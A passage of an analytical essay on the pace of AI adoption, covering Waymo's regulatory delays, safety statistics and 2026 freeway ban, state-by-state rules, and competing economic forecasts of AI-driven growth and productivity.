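Waymo had access to enough vehicles. By mid-2018 it had agreements to buy up to 82,000 from Jaguar and Chrysler, and it has used only a few thousand. It also had permission in some of the places where it wanted to start. Arizona's governor welcomed driverless tests in 2015, and Texas has allowed driverless cars statewide since September 2017. Phoenix still had to wait until 2020 and Austin until 2024.

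Regulators caused some delay. Waymo gave free driverless rides in San Francisco for about nine months before California let it charge for them in August 2023. General Motors asked the federal government in February 2022 for permission to build a robotaxi with no steering wheel, and was still waiting for an answer when it shelved the vehicle in July 2024. But these delays lasted months or a couple of years, whereas 25 years passed between the 1995 drives and the opening in Phoenix.

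Proving that a car is safe also takes time, however well it drives. Crashes kill about 1.2 Americans per 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet would have to cover about 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. Waymo (2023) reported completing its first million driverless miles. In the spring of 2026 its cars covered about 51 million miles in three months, and at that rate 250 million would take about 15 months.

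Testing driverless cars has an advantage over long drug trials, because a thousand cars can gather evidence a thousand times as fast as one. But someone has to let the fleet grow before that evidence is available.

### Waymo's safety record

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week. At the spring's pace, it drives about 200 million miles a year, or one in every 16,000 miles that Americans drive. Its mileage has been growing 2.4-fold a year. If that continued, Waymo would account for a tenth of American driving by about 2035 and would need roughly seven million cars. A shortage of vehicles could then limit its growth. Nobody can yet buy a car that drives itself in all conditions, so Yudkowsky's remark about self-driving cars still holds.

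The best-known safety figures come from Waymo itself, which compares its 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 with human driving in the same areas. It reports 82% fewer crashes that injured anybody (about 183, where human drivers would have had 1,024) and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death (three, where human drivers would have had 58).

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It calculates the human crash rate by dividing the crashes in police records by the miles people drove in the same counties, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It counts every crash, regardless of fault. It raises the human rate for injury crashes because NHTSA estimates that 32% of them are not reported to police. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction would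 be about 74%.

Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but it publishes the data, and peer-reviewed journals have published its methods. Outside researchers have also found large reductions. IIHS studied about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police.

The results for individual cities are less consistent. In San Francisco, IIHS found a reduction of only 35%, while Waymo's analysis shows a 90% fall in injury crashes, its largest in any city. The studies count different crashes over different periods, so both could be right, but the size of the benefit clearly depends on the comparison.

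An average human driver is also a rather low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software keeps changing, so old miles may be poor evidence of how the car drives today. Waymo drove nearly two-thirds of its miles in the latest year, though, which weakens that objection.

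Crash statistics also miss failures that do not end in a crash. In March 2026 a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. The Verge Today points out that such incidents rarely appear in the federal data.

### The November freeway ban

Freeways were supposed to be easy for driverless cars, according to Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026). They have no pedestrians or cross traffic, and the automated cars of 1995 did well on them. Even so, Waymo did not offer freeway trips to the public in California until November 2025.

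In May 2026 Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide after several cars drove into sections closed for roadworks. The cars had passed ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. In a June recall report, the company described more than a dozen such cases. It changed its software and began restoring freeway rides in late July.

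On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, although California has no authority there.

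About a week after the ban, Waymo issued two recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over police directing traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that they covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Such a recall usually means a software update. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* gives a lower count of 3,871 and says Waymo had sent out an update for the police signals but was still working on one for the closed lanes.

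This delay is mainly a failure of capability, since the cars repeated the mistake after the company tried to fix it. Torchinsky (2026), in *Waymo Is Taking Their Cars Off All US Highways*, argues that driving requires understanding more than the rules of the road and the physics of a car. A person who sees cones and a parked truck with flashing lights expects to find workers behind them. More intelligent AI might well solve this, so the ban is an awkward example for a pragmatist.

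### Why a few failures can stop a safe system

Waymo's 82% figure covers only surface streets. The company says it has too few freeway miles for a proper comparison, so California had no equivalent figure for freeways to weigh against the incidents.

The absence of injuries is weak evidence as well. If Waymo's cars have driven into closed lanes 16 times without hurting anyone, the chance that such a mistake injures somebody could still be as high as 17%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Regulators should therefore act before a worker is killed.

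Another reason is that every car runs much the same software. If one Waymo drives into a construction site, that suggests thousands of others would do the same in its place, and on 5 November three of them made the same mistake. When a person does it, the police can deal with that driver, and the mistake is little evidence of how other people drive. California can also restrict a whole fleet by changing one permit, which no official can do to human drivers, although about 900 people a year die in crashes in American work zones.

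Cruise's collapse shows how much trust matters after a failure. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California suspended the company's permits, partly on the grounds that Cruise had withheld footage of the dragging. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis 14 months later.

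A pragmatist can reasonably see the freeway ban as useful caution. It applies only to the roads where the cars failed and leaves the city service running. Before lifting the ban, California wants proof that the cars can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, but it has set no timetable. If the ban is still in place a year after the cars are fixed, the same pragmatist could fairly call it needless delay.

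Broader demands for perfection would do more harm. Reimer thinks robotaxis must become "magnitudes safer" than people to expand. On Waymo's figures, every million driverless miles already prevents about three injury crashes. If a rule kept 50 million of those miles a year off the road until the cars improved, and people drove them instead, there would be about 155 more injury crashes a year. RAND modelling cited by Waymo found that introducing slightly safer cars early prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The argument is strong, but it assumes that an early disaster would not turn the public against the technology, as Cruise's accident nearly did in San Francisco.

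Better safety data would make the choice easier. Companies must report their crashes to the federal government but not their mileage, and IIHS found that only Waymo volunteers it. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates. Congress or NHTSA could require every company to report mileage, which would take no advance in AI.

### The same cars under different rules

If permission determines how quickly driverless cars spread, they should spread faster where the rules are looser. Waymo's mileage provides a rough test. The figures below combine its latest totals with totals for June 2024 from The Verge Today and for June 2025 from EVMagz.

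| Area | Rules | Driverless miles, year to June 2025 | Driverless miles, year to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | Light state rules | 31 million | 46 million |
| San Francisco Bay Area | Approval from two state agencies | 24 million | 53 million |
| Los Angeles | Approval from two state agencies | 16 million | 51 million |
| Austin | State law stops the city adding its own rules | 3 million | 18 million |
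| New York City | A person must sit behind the wheel | None | None |

Among the places that allow driverless cars, looser rules have not meant more driving. California regulates Waymo more strictly than Arizona does, but Waymo's mileage grew much faster in California. The Californian markets are larger and Phoenix had a head start, so this does not show that strict rules help. It does suggest that, once a state allows driverless cars, market size and the company's own plans matter more than how strict the regulator is.

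In February 2026 New York Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal to allow robotaxis in the state outside New York City. Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, attributes Waymo's exclusion from the city to the mayor, the taxi lobby and labour unions. Scott Alexander put Waymo's regulatory delay at about five years, but it was close to zero in Phoenix and has no end date in New York.

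Evidence of safety has not settled the debate over driverless cars. In July researchers at Hunter College, led by the former city traffic commissioner Sam Schwartz, reported that Waymo's cars were less safe than New York's for-hire vehicles. They retracted the study after Waymo found serious flaws in it (Nessen, 2026, *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*). In their revised version, Waymo's cars had 62% fewer injury crashes. Schwartz conceded that the cars were perhaps "not as bad as we made it sound", but he remains a leading sceptic.

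Lobbying money has not settled the question either. Uber and Waymo spent more than $15 million lobbying New York state in the first half of 2026 and did not get everything they wanted (Jefferson, 2026, *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*). Most of that money, $12.7 million, came from an Uber-backed group campaigning on insurance, so the total is a poor measure of what a determined campaign for robotaxis could do. In September a new group backed by Waymo began such a campaign, and it has recruited a former head of the state's motor vehicle department.

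Tesla provides the closest thing to a controlled comparison. In early September it launched its Cybercab, a taxi with no steering wheel, in six cities in Texas and Florida. *Autonomous Tesla Cybercabs hit the streets of New York City* (Khalifeh, 2026) reports that in the same weeks a version with a steering wheel was driving around New York with a person at the wheel. The company and the period are the same, so the rules probably explain much of the difference. But Tesla might have wanted a driver in New York's traffic anyway, and without Tesla's mileage figures nobody can say whether Texas or New York made the better decision.

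Other countries also show that legal permission can be necessary but not enough. Officials in Wuhan opened much of the city to driverless taxis, and by the end of October 2025 the Chinese company Baidu reported 250,000 driverless rides a week across the cities where it operates, a level Waymo had reached that April. Britain passed a law for driverless cars in May 2024 but did not plan to bring it fully into force until the second half of 2027, so companies there have had to wait. Germany legalised driverless vehicles in approved areas in 2021, before any of these services had grown large, but at the end of 2025 it still had no public driverless taxi service.

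## Adoption, productivity and growth across the economy

Economic growth is the broadest test of the claim that AI will transform the world within a few years, because it covers everything people pay for, including taxis, drug trials and legal advice. Waymo drives about one in every 16,000 American miles, so even a perfect robotaxi would barely affect this year's economic statistics. Forecasts of AI's contribution to annual growth range from less than a tenth of a percentage point to about 30 points. An economy growing 2% a year is 22% larger after a decade, while one growing 30% a year is nearly 14 times as large.

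### What the forecasts measure

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 forecasts published between 2023 and 2025 and charts them in two groups, "AI Insiders" and "Economists and Institutionalists". According to Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), nearly all the economists in the chart expect AI to add less than 3% a year to growth, while the insiders expect far more, up to 30%.

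Cunningham labels the measure "annual excess growth", which should mean growth beyond what the economy would have managed without AI. His own notes on the studies show that they do not all report that:

| Forecast | Figure listed | What the study estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Daron Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.07% | Extra growth in American output from the same labour and capital |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025 | 0.15% | Extra American output, averaged over the years to 2035 |
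| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 1.5% | Extra growth in output per worker, once most businesses have adopted AI |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2023 | 2.8% | Extra productivity growth in a hopeful scenario |
| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | 18% | Total growth if AI can do every task within 20 years |
| Epoch AI's GATE model, 2025 | 30% | Total growth of the world economy by 2035 |

The top two figures are totals, so they include the 2% or 3% a year that the economy would probably have grown anyway. Subtracting that growth hardly narrows the gap. The studies' different assumptions about AI matter more. Korinek and Suh suppose that AI can do everything, while Acemoglu supposes that it affects 4.6% of tasks. Anton Korinek co-wrote both the 2.8% forecast and the 18% one.

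The 30% figure comes from a model whose lead author, Ege Erdil, says he does not personally predict that US growth will average 30% over the next ten years. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) presents the model as a bridge between economists and AI practitioners. The model implies that the best level of AI investment in 2025 was about $25 trillion, but companies invested only a few hundred billion. Either investors missed an extraordinary opportunity or they know about obstacles that the model leaves out.

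Acemoglu assumes that AI could help with 20% of tasks in the American economy and that companies will find it profitable in 23% of those within ten years, which is 4.6% of all tasks. In his calculation, AI cuts labour costs in those tasks by 27%. Labour makes up a little over half of all costs, so productivity rises by about 0.7% over the decade.

These inputs are now very dated. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, which is a poor guide to chatbots and a worse one to agents that can work alone for a day. If AI could profitably do 60% of tasks and halved their labour costs, the same arithmetic would give a gain of about 17%, or 1.6% a year. Economists agree partly because the IMF and Penn Wharton forecasts use the same 23% and the European Central Bank's follows the same method.

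In a survey published in March 2026, five groups, including employees of AI companies, answered the same questions. The median respondent in each group expected annual growth of about 2.5%. The insiders on Cunningham's chart may therefore be unusual for insiders. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave exceptionally rapid AI progress a 14% chance.

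Respondents also had to suppose that this rapid progress would happen by 2030. *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) reports that, on that assumption, they expected growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, up from 2.4% in 2025, and roughly ten million fewer jobs. This is much better evidence of a real disagreement than the chart is, because economists expect growth far below 30% even when they assume the capabilities that technologists forecast.

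In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), Ben Moll and Alex Imas, two economists who think a capabilities explosion is already under way, suggest starting with income levels instead of growth rates. Doubling a country's income in 15 years takes growth of only 4.7% a year, while a tenfold increase takes 16.6%. They consider 4% to 5% a year, which they call "massive", a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. Amodei has said that AI could push growth to 10% or 15%. Moll and Imas have bet money that American output per person will not grow by 15% in any year through 2033. They could be badly wrong about their baseline and still win that bet, for example if growth reached 12%.

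### Debates that changed few minds

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts estimated, among other things, the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any single year before 2100. The format encouraged agreement, since participants explained their reasoning, read one another's arguments, and could win rewards for predicting the other group's answers.

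According to Asterisk, the median superforecaster's estimate fell from 5% to 2.5%, while the median AI expert began and finished at 25%. The experts' median estimate therefore went from five times the superforecasters' to ten times.

The institute then tried a smaller and more intensive version, an "adversarial collaboration" with 22 people who disagreed about AI. Each spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarise the other side's arguments to that side's satisfaction, but their forecasts did not converge either.

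Asterisk's essay, by a sceptic who has argued about explosive growth for years, concludes that the arguments on both sides are weak. Weak evidence rightly changes people's minds only a little, so they stay close to their starting beliefs, which come from a lifetime of experience that has almost nothing to do with AI.

Both groups can reason correctly from the same evidence and still end up further apart in percentage points. Suppose they see evidence that is twice as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it is not. Someone who starts with a 2.5% probability of explosive growth should move to 4.9%, and someone who starts at 25% should move to 40%. Moving from 2.5% to 25% would require evidence 13 times as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it is not.

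The explanation fits the AI experts, who kept their estimate, better than the superforecasters, who halved theirs. Something in the debate persuaded the superforecasters, even if it was only learning that others in their group were sceptical too. Their poor forecast for the Mathematical Olympiad doesn't settle who was right, because that question was about capability.

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) is more hopeful, because it traces the differences among forecasts to specific assumptions that people can already test. The two explanations are compatible. Better data should eventually outweigh anyone's starting beliefs, but those data are not yet available.

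Sceptics of rapid AI-driven growth have a good historical reason for their view. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate, the economist Matt Clancy granted that growth had accelerated before and had sometimes reached double digits, but noted that nobody typically credits those episodes to a sudden influx of intelligence. East Asia's fast-growing economies borrowed technology, built factories and moved farmers into them. Technologists can correctly answer that history has not tested the idea, because no economy has ever had such an influx, but this leaves them relying on theory.

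### More workers without more people

Clancy's opponent in that debate, Tamay Besiroglu, had set out a detailed theory with Erdil in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). They define explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous record by more than 30%, and they think the odds of widespread automation followed by such growth this century are "about even".

Today, a country can turn its output into more machines, but it cannot build more people to operate them, so each extra machine adds less than the one before. AI that does people's work would remove this limit, because companies could build workers as well. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as

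Y = A × K^β

where K is everything that investment can increase, now including AI workers, and A is the level of technology. Research raises A, though new ideas get harder to find. An estimate for the American economy implies that doubling research spending eventually raises A by about 25%, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.32. Growth then accelerates whenever β is above 0.68.

When β is exactly 0.68, doubling K raises output by 60% directly, and the extra research adds 25% on top of that. Together they double output, so the next doubling of K takes as long as the last. With a larger β, output more than doubles, and each doubling of K takes less time than the one before.

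Their second argument needs no new technology at all, only cheap artificial workers. On their assumptions, growth exceeds 30% a year if

cost of one AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is the share of output that a society saves and invests. They take a common estimate of how much computing a human brain does, multiply by the price of chips, and get $15,000 per worker. A savings rate of 20% would then be enough, and many countries already save that much.

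If the estimate of the brain's computing power is five times too low, a worker costs $75,000 and the required savings rate is 62%, which no large economy has sustained. Such estimates differ by factors of thousands, so this second argument proves little by itself. Falling chip prices would strengthen the argument, however, and Erdil and Besiroglu deliberately held those prices constant.

They consider nine objections and find none decisive. Regulation could prevent explosive growth, for example, but they think this would generally take lasting global coordination. They acknowledge that land, energy and other inputs that nobody can increase quickly might slow growth, and that their models go well beyond the data economists have tested them on.

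Both arguments assume AI that can replace people across most or all of the economy. They therefore describe what happens after machines can do jobs such as plumbing and teaching kindergarten, and are much less informative about the years before that.

### What weak links do to growth

Jones and Tonetti model those earlier years. In their model, every product takes many tasks, and a firm gives each task to a machine or a person, whichever is cheaper. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 in the main version. Economists often illustrate the effect of a weak link with the space shuttle Challenger, as Conversable Economist recounts. In 1986, cold weather made its rubber seals, called O-rings, brittle, and the failure of this simple part destroyed the spacecraft.

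No government agency records how many tasks machines have taken over, so to calibrate the model, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's research tool list essential tasks in several industries and estimate how far each one was automated in different years. By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Combining the estimates with official data on output, labour and capital, they find that machines' productivity at a given task grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. In the computer industry the gap was 9.5 points.

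They also calculate what would have happened if automation had stopped in 1950 while the machines already in use kept improving. At least 87% of the productivity growth since then would have disappeared. Most of the gain therefore came from giving machines new tasks rather than from improving them at old ones, which counts against the expectation that brilliant software alone will transform the economy.

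The authors call their measurement "heroic", and it needs to be. If ChatGPT's estimates of the pace of automation were twice too high, the 3.6-point gap would shrink to 0.1. They then run the model forward twice:

| | Machines improve as in business generally | Machines everywhere improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per person at the start, in 2020 | 2% | 4.2% |
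| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | Above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person compared with the old trend | 13% higher in 2060 | Infinite before 2060 |
| If people must always do 3% of tasks | Growth eventually falls to 0.5% | No explosion |

A single number, Φ, decides which way the economy goes. It measures the feedback by which automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. Below 1, growth settles at a steady rate. Above 1, it accelerates without limit. Jones and Tonetti give an approximation:

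Φ ≈ (growth in people's productivity + automation rate ÷ (1 − elasticity)) ÷ initial growth of the economy

For business generally, this is (0.5% + 1.7% ÷ 0.7) ÷ 3%, or just under 1. For the computer industry, where the automation rate is 4%, it is about 2.

The slower simulation therefore avoids an explosion by a small margin. Increasing the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.4, with the other numbers unchanged, raises Φ to about 1.1, which makes growth explosive. But with growth starting at 2%, a rough formula in their appendix would put the explosion some 450 years away. In growth theory, "explosive" means only that growth eventually goes to infinity, so an economist can accept that growth is explosive without expecting anything unusual this century.

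The faster simulation already looks too fast. In it, growth rises from 4.2% in 2020 towards 6% in 2030, so Americans' incomes should now be growing by around 5% a year, but the whole economy grew by only 2.4% in 2025. Jones and Tonetti consider the simulation an extreme case. Machines outside the computer industry do not yet improve the way computers do, though a sudden jump in robotics could still change that.

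Bayesian Investor expects weak links to keep limiting growth after 2030, but thinks they will mostly be things like energy supplies and will no longer include human labour. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may do for decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor accepts this example but replies that nobody needs such work to expand an industrial empire.

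Each side has a point, because gross domestic product (GDP) and industrial capacity measure different things. If robots built factories very quickly, the price of factory goods could collapse and people could spend most of their money on nurses, teachers and houses in good locations, so GDP would grow only modestly. Accelerationists who promise abundance have to care about the supply of those services and houses, while doomers worried about an AI that no longer needs people can focus on industrial capacity.

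Moll and Imas set five conditions for double-digit growth. Automation must be fast across the whole economy, people must keep spending on whatever AI automates, there must be buyers for the extra output and firms willing to invest, cyberattacks must not destroy much of the gain, and automated research must make technology itself improve explosively. They concede that a textbook growth model with innocuous-looking numbers produces explosive growth, because the model implicitly assumes all five.

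Technologists give the least attention to the condition about buyers. *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’*, a December 2026 post from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, observes that most economic studies of AI estimate how much more people could produce, and few consider what the extra output would be for. The post cites Anthropic's scenarios, in which growth is 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% a year. In the fastest-growing scenario, unemployment is 12% overall and 18% among people who do cognitive work. With so many people earning no salary, finding buyers for the economy's output would probably require large government transfers or a great deal of spending by the owners of capital.

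### The American figures for 2026

A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% use it daily.

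That is fast for a technology that most people first tried in late 2022, and much faster than electric motors spread through factories. But asking a chatbot for help every few months doesn't change how someone works, so the daily figure is a better guide to such changes.

The evidence on profits supports the pragmatists more clearly. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), only 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect, however small, on their operating profit. That share was the same as before, even though the models had improved greatly in the meantime.

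Output per hour is harder to interpret. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that it was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, about the average since 1947 and at the low end of the past two years. Frey (2026) notes in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* that output per hour grew by roughly 3% a year during the computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s. He prefers a San Francisco Federal Reserve measure that removes the effect of working people and machines harder, which shows productivity growth of only 0.2% in the year to the end of 2025.

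Even a real benefit from AI would be hard to detect in these numbers. If each of the 16% who use AI daily gets 10% more done, output per hour rises by 1.6%, or 0.4 percentage points a year since ChatGPT appeared. Productivity growth often changes by more than that from one year to the next for reasons unrelated to AI.

The economy as a whole looks stronger. Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026) gives the government's revised estimate, which business investment in AI helped to raise. That is an annual rate, so the economy grew by about 1.1% in the quarter. A new data centre adds to GDP during construction, whether or not anyone ever uses it profitably, so the figure reflects how much companies are investing in AI and gives very little evidence of what they have gained from it.

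AI revenue is the best evidence for fast diffusion. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). This twelvefold increase suggests that customers find its products useful. Yet $17 billion is only about 0.2% of quarterly American GDP, and some of the revenue comes from abroad. Quarter-on-quarter growth also slowed, from about 144% to about 47%.

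If Anthropic's revenue kept growing 47% a quarter, it would overtake the American economy in about four years. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such trends prove nothing by themselves, just as a driver's acceleration does not show that the car will exceed the speed of light. People also need to know what will stop the trend, or why nothing will, which is what the argument about bottlenecks is about.

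These figures can't yet show which camp is right, because the camps mostly agree about 2026. Amodei expects five to ten years of rapid progress to begin when powerful AI arrives, and in AI 2027 the robot factories come after superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor have always expected gradual adoption. In the slower of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, an economy whose growth eventually explodes is indistinguishable for 75 years from one that eventually stagnates.

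The share of income paid to workers could become informative sooner. Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to the International Business Times (December 2026), and 2026 may be the first year below half since records began in 1929. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the share of income that goes to the owners of machines rises to 100% if machines take over every task, and falls to zero if some tasks always need people. One low year could reflect high profits at a few large companies, but a decline lasting several years, as AI took over more work, would be much harder for a pragmatist to dismiss.

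### The productivity J-curve

Messer (2026) argues in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* that the boom will stay out of the productivity data until companies stop using AI to cut costs and start using it to build. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson give a more precise account of such delays, the productivity J-curve. When a general-purpose technology arrives, firms spend heavily on redesigning jobs, retraining staff and cleaning up data. Statisticians count the hours spent on this work but miss most of the value it creates. Measured productivity therefore dips at first and rises steeply later, like the letter J.

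Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop producing and rebuild the firm's procedures around AI. Output falls from $10 million to $9 million a year with the same staff, so measured productivity drops by 10%. In the third year, all 100 return to production and each makes 15% more than before. Output rises to $11.5 million, and productivity appears to grow by 28% in a single year. The real improvement is 15%, and it comes from the previous two years' work.

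The owners of early electric factories went through something similar, and the J-curve gives accelerationists a plausible explanation for the flat productivity figures for 2026. But productivity would also be flat if AI were doing nothing. McKinsey's figures do not settle the question, because a firm that is still reorganising would also report no extra profit.

However, hidden investment can't explain weak productivity growth indefinitely. A constant amount of it lowers the level of measured output but not its growth. To hide one percentage point of growth every year, it has to rise each year by another 1% of GDP, or about $300 billion in the United States. After five years, companies would be putting around $1.5 trillion a year into unmeasured reorganisation. That is conceivable for a few years but not for decades, and firms that finished reorganising early should start to become more productive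 than their competitors well before then. If firms that use AI heavily are no more productive than similar firms by the early 2030s, the J-curve will be a poor explanation for the lack of gains.
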